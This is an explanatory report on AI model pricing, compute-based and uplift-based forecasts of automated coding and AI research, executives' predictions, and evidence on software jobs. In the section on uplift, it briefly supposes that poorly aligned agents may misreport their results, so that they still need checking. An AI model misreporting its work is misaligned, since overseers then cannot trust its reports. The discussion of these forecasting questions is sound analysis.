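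Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was unsure it had enough computing power. It postponed the removal more than once, then in July made the model a permanent part of its $100 and $200 plans, where subscribers could use it for up to half of their usage limit. Subscribers on the $20 plan had to buy credits to use it. Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced Anthropic to change its mind.

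Subscriptions also hide the cost of heavy use. In June, Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and using about $1,000 of tokens from each at list price. Even if those tokens cost only 30% of the list price to produce, each company was spending about $300 a month to serve him. Light users may make up the difference, since many people pay for more than they use. But a subscriber who runs agents all day probably pays less than the tokens cost to produce. Large companies can no longer buy these plans.

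Some low prices were also temporary or came with conditions. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 per million tokens and scheduled the price to double on 1 December. Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for its coding model Muse Spark 1.2, but only $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let Meta use their data to improve its products. Few employers could accept those terms for private code.

### Whether prices can last if hardware gains slow

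List prices seem to be well above the cost of running the models. With a 70% margin, running costs could more than triple before a company lost money on each token. But the margin also has to pay for staff and for training the next model, and OpenAI had yet to make a profit by December 2025. A company could probably keep its prices low if it stopped training new models, but to keep enlarging its training runs it needs the margin, more customers or outside investors. In August, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, based on Anthropic's plans for new computing capacity.

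A fixed level of AI ability would keep getting cheaper even if hardware improved more slowly. In the science results from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls 5.3-fold a year, the product of 1.43 from hardware, 3.2 from efficiency and about 1.15 from competition. Efficiency gains alone would cut the price 3.2-fold a year, halving it about every 7 months instead of every 5. But those gains might slow too, because some depend on new chips and others on copying ever-larger models.

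A shortage of chips could have a larger effect than slower improvement in each chip, because companies might raise prices or ration access even as running costs fell. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open ones. At OpenAI's October level of 5.7 agent days per researcher, each person needs about 1.9 agents running around the clock. With the best models, the memory would support between 17 million and 90 million people at that level, if they spread their use evenly over the day and nobody used the chips for anything else. Ten times the use per person would reduce this to between 1.7 million and 9 million people. There may be enough capacity for agents to help most software engineers, but not for everyone to use the best models as heavily as OpenAI's researchers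 do.

If prices fall more slowly, the newest AI abilities would take longer to compete with human work on price. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can first do a large software job for $50,000. If a person would do the same job for $5,000, the AI's price has to fall tenfold before it can compete, even if it always succeeds and nobody has to check its work. That takes 12 months if prices fall tenfold a year, 17 months if they fall fivefold and 25 months if they fall threefold.

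## How forecasting models turn computing growth into a date

Forecasters who start from computing power estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs, then work out when developers will have it. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, used this method. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that efficiency would grow 30% a year and it grew about 200%. The article puts growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold a year. On her efficiency assumption, effective compute would have grown 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7-fold a year, but it actually grew 3.6 × 3 = 10.8-fold. A millionfold increase takes about nine years at the first rate and less than six at the second.

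The AI Futures Model uses the same approach but also accounts for the help AI gives researchers. The AI Futures Project described the current version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and has revised its forecasts three times since.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from projections of a leading company's computing power and its human workforce. It then repeats these steps:

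1. It adds up the coding that engineers and AI agents do.
2. It combines this coding labour with the compute available for experiments, which gives the rate at which the company can run experiments.
3. It multiplies that rate by "research taste", meaning how well the researchers choose experiments and learn from them.
4. The resulting research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and with it effective compute.
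5. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the coding and has better research taste, which speeds up the next round.

Extra workers help less and less because they have to work in parallel. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so four times as many engineers count the same as the original engineers working twice as fast. It then combines labour and compute with a standard formula from economics:

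X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the rate of experiments, L is the square root of coding labour, and C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65. α sets the weight on compute. ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and its median value is −0.155, so a shortage of either slows research somewhat.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a company gets 100 times as much coding labour but no more chips. L rises tenfold, and the company runs experiments only about 2.9 times as fast. It would get the same speedup from about 35 times as much experiment compute and no extra labour.

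Research taste matters because a company can waste its experiments on bad ideas. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. In the model, AI's taste improves steadily as effective compute multiplies. An Automated Coder might still have worse taste than the company's best people, so the Superhuman AI Researcher comes later.

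The model uses a fixed projection of computing growth, which doesn't change with AI's success. In Epoch AI's GATE model, by contrast, investors put more money into computing as AI automates more work. The fixed projection is reasonable for a year or two, since companies have already ordered most of the chips, but it could be too high or too low by 2030. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, noted in August that its computing figures dated from the previous December and that he now expected more investment.

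The project corrected its forecasting model in two ways in August. The model had assumed that people alone produced today's pace of progress, then added AI's contribution. This partly counted AI's contribution twice and made the dates too early. The model had also assumed that a better method would speed up research immediately. In the corrected version, a company has to train a new AI model with the method before its agents improve, which makes very sudden acceleration less likely.

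### How much effective compute an Automated Coder needs

Nobody can calculate from theory how much effective compute it would take for a leading company to prefer its AI to its engineers. The project's forecasters therefore extend another trend until it reaches a level they think an Automated Coder would have, and use the effective compute at that point as their estimate. They originally used only METR's time horizon. In August they added coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each forecaster gave the three methods different weights.

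To use the time horizon, a forecaster has to choose the length of task an Automated Coder could finish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, first chose tasks that would take a human three years, finished with 80% success. In April he cut the length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The project concedes that there may be no correct finite length.

The forecaster also has to decide whether doublings will speed up or slow down. Suppose the 80% horizon was 4 hours in May 2026 and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, which is nine doublings away. If each doubling takes 4 months, Kokotajlo's estimate in April, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in May 2029. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches that level about a year earlier, and if each takes 10% more, about a year and a half later. Requiring three years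 of work instead of one matters less, because it adds only 1.6 doublings.

A model's time horizon can depend as much on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and the horizon on randomly chosen work inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. The same model's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the company work. That is five or six doublings, or about two years of progress at 4 months per doubling.

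One advantage of the revenue method is that revenue is easy to measure. So far, the leading company's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relation to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between 5-fold and 7-fold a year. At those rates, a revenue guess that is wrong by a factor of ten would move the date by 14 to 17 months.

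Coding uplift gets the most weight. METR argued in February that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much more than time horizons do, because uplift measures AI's usefulness more directly. The full model takes two inputs, how much faster AI makes engineers today and how quickly that speedup is growing, and finds the level of effective compute at which AI could do all of the coding. However, nobody can measure uplift well, which weakens this method.

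All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, but it is only a modest sign because they chose the inputs for all three. They mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. The methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would affect all three dates.

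### A simple uplift calculation

The project also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can work out by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U0 is today's uplift, UA is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months, then

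months until an Automated Coder = d × log2((UA − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time:

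| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | 3.5-month doubling | 5-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | 2.7 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

All three starting values are defensible. The lowest comes from METR's follow-up trial and the highest from Anthropic's staff survey, and the true value is probably between them. The final threshold affects the date much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by only three and a half months.

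The forecasters based the doubling time mainly on Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's earlier trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

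These surveys are a poor basis for a trend. The first figure is the median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from asking different people and combining their answers differently. Constant exaggeration would do less harm, because if everyone always reported three times the true value of uplift minus 1, the starting point would be wrong but the doubling time would still be correct.

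Uplift might also stop growing exponentially. Halstead suggests that unreliable judgment or poor alignment could become the main obstacle. An agent that misreports its results needs checking however fast it codes, so further gains in technical skill would save less time. In the full model, uplift instead doubles faster as AI approaches the ability to do every coding task.

### What slower hardware growth would do to the date

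The simple uplift calculation has no term for chips, so it can't show the effect of a hardware slowdown. For that, a forecaster has to work with effective compute. If a milestone is n doublings away, physical compute grows by a factor of g a year and efficiency by a factor of s, then

years until the milestone = n / log2(g × s)

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the milestone needs ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

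| Physical compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Time to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 41 months |
| 2.5-fold for two years, then 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 47 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 55 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 76 months |

Cutting the growth of physical compute from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold delays the milestone by 14 months if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly, though, because its gains partly depend on compute. If efficiency growth also fell, to 2-fold, the delay would be almost three years.

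A slowdown matters much less to nearby milestones. If a milestone needed only three doublings, the same cut in physical compute would delay it from about 12 months away to about 17. Pressure on money and chip supply seems more likely to slow growth in 2028 than in 2027, so it puts later forecast dates at much more risk than earlier ones.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they expected growth in both training compute and the research workforce to slow. The project's model therefore already allows for some slowdown, so the same slowdown is not a reason to push its late dates back again.

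### The August 2026 forecasts

None of the three forecasters simply accepts what the model gives. Each adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. These were their dates for an Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
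| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are just over two years apart, but the late tails of the forecasts differ by decades. Lifland gives a 10% chance that an Automated Coder will take more than 44 years to arrive. The AI Futures Project told a reader that such forecasts have long tails partly because computing and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years. If AI doesn't reach the milestone during the present boom, each further doubling of effective compute takes longer.

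Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier, after comparing real events with AI 2027, the project's 2025 scenario. His median is about six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, which leaves out the speed-up from automated research.

Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. An earlier version of the model had put a similar milestone in December 2028 while his own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could slow AI progress, at least where developers can't rely on AI-generated data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

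### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project's first model, from April 2025, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the first model did. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

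Some news reports misrepresented the new dates. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident that AI would match people in general by 2027.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but after seeing newer models they thought it was closer to 4 or 4.5. The popularity of coding agents also influenced them. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion.

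The August revision was smaller. It brought Kokotajlo's median forward by roughly half a year and Lifland's by a little less.

### Why the forecasters moved to 2027

In November, METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which led the project to change its forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

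All of the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Such an AI could also take over coding, so an Automated Coder should arrive no later. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes the parts of software work that an Automated Coder might leave to people, such as deciding what to build.

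They tried several ways of extending the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
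| Exponential growth in staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first method runs the model many times with different inputs, discards every run that doesn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, and takes the median date from the rest. The forecasters had considered these remaining cases very unlikely. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is partly why the date is so early. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

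The other methods are easier to follow, and most leave out further acceleration from automation. But four of the five depend on either METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, and the fifth depends on both. If the overall acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, there would have been little for the August model to explain.

The forecasters don't yet know why their model missed the acceleration. In an analysis they called highly preliminary, they examined changes to the model's inputs and structure. But they conclude that each extra point on the capability index must recently have added more to research speed than earlier points did. Greenblatt made a similar correction earlier in 2026, when he decided that AI becomes useful at a lower level of ability than he had thought.

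In December 2025, the project lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all of the coding. If METR is right, the project lowered it too far. The model could have been roughly right about how fast AI was improving but wrong about how soon that improvement would speed up research.

### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings but later argued that the forecasters had put too much weight on them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he estimates that experiment compute at twice its usual trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped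 researchers no more than before.

He also doubts the figures staff give for their own productivity. In his earlier analysis, a sevenfold gain in researchers' speed was enough to explain a 1.6-fold acceleration. But a gain that large implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, they would give up far less, and their answers imply a gain of only about 1.3-fold. In the same model, a gain of that size speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

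Tadepalli's two effects multiply to about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.12), so they don't account for a full doubling either. He thinks the true gain from AI is higher than OpenAI's survey implies, but not by a lot. His argument makes 1.7 look too high as an estimate of AI's share, but doesn't bring it down to 1.

Tadepalli thinks the return of Google DeepMind also counts against the November forecast. If better internal models kept a company ahead, OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled away from Google DeepMind, but the gap between the companies' public models has narrowed since the spring. This evidence is fairly weak, because the internal gap may be larger, and a company can catch up by using methods that others have already found.

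Another objection concerns research taste, which *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which the company can check by doing the run. The second is judging whether a higher score means the AI is more useful, which is much harder to check. In the project's model, AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin kept that rate for the first skill but lowered it to 0.5 for the second, the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

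The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, but METR's recent tests of judgment and Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work both suggest that hard-to-check skills are improving more slowly. The 20-month difference is about as large as the gap between the forecasters' November dates and their more cautious August ones.

### Other forecasts

In 2025, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for AI 2027, gave 2033 as its median date for a superhuman coder. Six months after the scenario came out, FutureSearch (2025) noted that it had expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, and it still argued for a slower path. It cited Andrej Karpathy, who had said the obstacle for coding agents was "actually making it work". FutureSearch's forecast predates nearly all of the progress that in 2026 led the AI Futures Project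 to adopt earlier dates.

METR's simpler model predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It dates from February 2026, nine months before METR's study of Anthropic. Because the model covers research as well as coding, its date should be later than a forecast for an Automated Coder. It also treats coding and research taste as a single skill, and METR warns that progress could be faster if much better taste made research far more efficient.

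Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody tries to slow AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters revised their forecasts in the right direction, but that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date when it is only a serious possibility.

These forecasters influence each other. Kokotajlo's doubling time drew on Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, and many forecasters changed their minds in the same week because of one study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes AI safety as a small world, where most people still think the most extreme risks are a few years away. The several forecasts that moved together in November are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

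### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

The AI Futures Project's forecasters agreed only in August to assume that nobody slows AI down. Their earlier documents implied that they had allowed for a possible government slowdown, but some forecasters had assumed there wouldn't be one. This makes comparisons between the August medians and earlier ones slightly unreliable, because part of any change could come from the new assumption.

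The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, as do ronbodkin's date of February 2029 and Mowshowitz's expectation for the end of 2028. An overall probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

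A slowdown has become easier to imagine. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei published a second essay in favour of pacing frontier AI, which proposes legislation and lists steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI has suggested that its measure of pretraining progress could help companies and governments set a pace. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so its forecasters are partly working to prevent the outcome they forecast.

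The hardware calculation gives a rough idea of the delay that a policy limiting computing power would cause. A cap that held physical compute to 1.5-fold growth a year would have the same effect as a chip shortage that slowed growth to that rate. A cap on training runs alone would have less effect, because companies could use the spare chips for experiments and for the agents that help run them.

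## Predictions by AI executives and what has happened to software jobs

The deadlines for several predictions about software work have already passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, which meant between June and September 2025. He added that within a year AI might be "writing essentially all of the code".

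Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but as a claim about programmers in general, his prediction failed. Even at Snap, a technology company keen to advertise its use of AI, the chief executive said in April 2026, seven months after the deadline, that AI wrote 65% of new code.

The prediction came closer to being true of Anthropic itself. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A month later Mike Krieger, who runs Anthropic's experimental products group, said the same of most of its products. The company's own count for May was lower, at more than 80% of merged code. That count is better evidence because it covers everything staff merged and doesn't rely on an executive's impression, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had reached 90% by May.

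### "Most, maybe all" of an engineer's work

Amodei's next prediction went beyond writing code. At a January 2026 discussion in Davos, he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model "doing most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. That window opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027.

He predicted what AI would be doing, which is a stricter test than what it could do. A fair standard would be that agents at a leading AI company complete most of the work engineers used to do, including testing and maintenance, without human help. The published figures fall short of that. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and in August Claude was doing only about a quarter of Anthropic's research from end to end. These figures cover research as well as software,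 but software engineering alone is unlikely to be far enough ahead to meet the standard by January.

Amodei may turn out to be about right on the weaker reading, that AI could do most of the tasks if somebody directed it and checked the results. He also hedged by starting with "I don't know". If he meant something like a 50% chance, a missed deadline would be only weak evidence against his judgment.

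Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious on the same stage. He said that coding is easier to automate than most science because people can verify the output, and that AI might still lack one or two ingredients needed to come up with the right question. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

Amodei has made one prediction that will be easier to score. In the March 2025 interview, he said that in two to four years (between March 2027 and March 2029), AI would be able to do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He gave this a probability of 70% or 80%.

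### The end of a job title

In February 2026, Cherny predicted that "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" by the end of the year and be replaced by "builder" (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). The words "start to" make this prediction very hard to get wrong, since a single company renaming its engineers would arguably be enough. It would be more useful to test whether the number of people employed as software engineers falls.

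Cherny doesn't seem to have meant that engineers would soon be useless. According to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'*, he wrote in the same month that great engineers mattered more than before, because somebody has to direct the agents, talk to customers and decide what to build. Anthropic was then advertising 26 software engineering jobs in infrastructure and 24 in product engineering and design.

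Cherny repeated the prediction to CNN in November, but news outlets reported the interview differently. Infobae reported that he expected software engineering jobs to begin disappearing before the end of 2026, though he couldn't say how long the change would take. According to iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, he predicted that the profession would begin to change considerably by then and that engineers' work would become much broader. The iDNES.cz version has largely come true at AI companies, where many engineers now write little code by hand. Infobae's version has little support so far, and CNN pointed out that the occupation still existed a few weeks before the deadline.

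Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a bolder prediction in January 2025, that AI would be doing the work of most mid-level engineers by the end of that year. ITPro noted two months after the deadline that this hadn't happened. These executives have tended to predict changes too early, and they have been further off about the end of a job than about how much code AI will write. All of them have products to sell, so some skepticism seems sensible. Still, someone who ignored Amodei in March 2025 would have been very surprised by how Anthropic's engineers were working a year later.

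### Forecasters who graded themselves

AI 2027 makes many numerical predictions so that its scenario can be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared each numerical prediction for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each one a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure was about 0.65. In July, after more data came in, they raised it to about 0.75, based on a preliminary analysis.

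| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Spending on coding agents grew faster than the agents' scores on the standard test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, while revenue exceeded the prediction. In a separate survey, forecasters also overestimated the benchmark score for the end of 2025, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

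The overall score depends a good deal on how it is calculated. For the February data, it is about 0.65 if the predictions are grouped by type before averaging and 0.75 if they are averaged individually. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of AI's effect on research speed, mostly because they had changed their minds about how large it was at the start.

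The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between about the end of 2027 and mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the pace has since risen.

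Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed far slower efficiency gains than actually occurred, and in 2026 she made a smaller mistake in the same direction. On 14 January she predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within a few weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

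Nobody can check that guess exactly, because METR's January tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Extending the April 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview at METR's later pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, gives about 75 hours in December. That is well above her original range and somewhat below her revised guess.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also gave a reason progress on long projects might surprise people again. People can't usefully split up the debugging of one failed test, but they can split up a month-long project, and nearly always one that takes several years. So agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some acting as managers who divide up the work. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. She put the chance that AI research would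 be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%, and with less than a month left, it looks as if that won't happen.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best recent evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divides them into five groups.

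Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

Most of the 19% gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into these jobs, rather than dismissing those already in them. The figure covers all highly exposed occupations, not just software engineering, and the pattern remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

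Whether AI caused the gap is much less clear, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google economists blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made it more expensive for companies to expand. But the gap remains after the new version of the study adjusts for how much each occupation depends on interest rates, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates also wouldn't obviously explain why the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid.

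Other findings count against AI as the main cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for how much education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and leave out new ones. Exposed occupations were already diverging from other occupations around the pandemic. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. Coding agents can't explain the early part of that decline, because companies didn't start using them widely until 2025.

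AI has had little visible effect on the workforce as a whole. Total employment in the ADP sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. Studies from 2025 by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues also found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs.

The most relevant estimate for software comes from economists at the Federal Reserve, whose results Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The economists found that employment of American coders is still growing, but since ChatGPT it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. For example, if employment grew 2% a year instead of 5%, after three and a half years it would be about 7% higher than at the start, but about 10% lower than with 5% growth. The study defines coders broadly, by their skills,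 and can't count people who left a job to work for themselves, so the true effect may be smaller.

Job advertisements are more up to date than payroll data but have become harder to trust. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoff announcements are a worse guide than either. Narayanan and Kapoor examined layoffs that made headlines in 2026 and found causes other than AI in every case. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February and attributed the cuts to AI, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings, and many of the cuts were in its augmented reality division, not among programmers across the company. Intuit's chief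 executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" when the press linked the company's 3,000 job cuts to its deals with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Executives have reasons to mention AI when they cut jobs, whether or not it caused the cuts. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. In another, 21% of executives had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

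Since March 2025, New York has required companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected in the state. Companies may be under-reporting, because ticking the box brings bad publicity and leaving it blank has no downside. But only extensive under-reporting could hide a wave of layoffs caused by AI.

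### Whether the rest of the job resists automation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has already taken over much of the execution, so making that part instant and perfect would change little. In their view, deciding requires an understanding of users, markets and regulations. When AI becomes good enough to make some of these decisions, every competitor can use it for them, and people move on to harder decisions that still give a company an advantage. Delivery needs somebody who is accountable, and society can keep requiring this by law even if the technical obstacles disappear.

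Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, where coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This is about what one would expect if writing code took up a quarter of the work. Speeding up that quarter eightfold would reduce the total time from 1 to 0.75 + 0.25/8 = 0.78, which allows about 28% more output. Earlier surveys found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so a quarter is plausible. (A release can contain more or less than it used to, though, so the number of releases may understate the gain.)

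The strongest reply is that agents may learn to do the rest too. Amodei made this point in March 2025, in the same answer as his 90% prediction. He agreed that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure, and said people would become more productive as long as such tasks remained. But he expected AI to eventually take over "all those little islands" as well.

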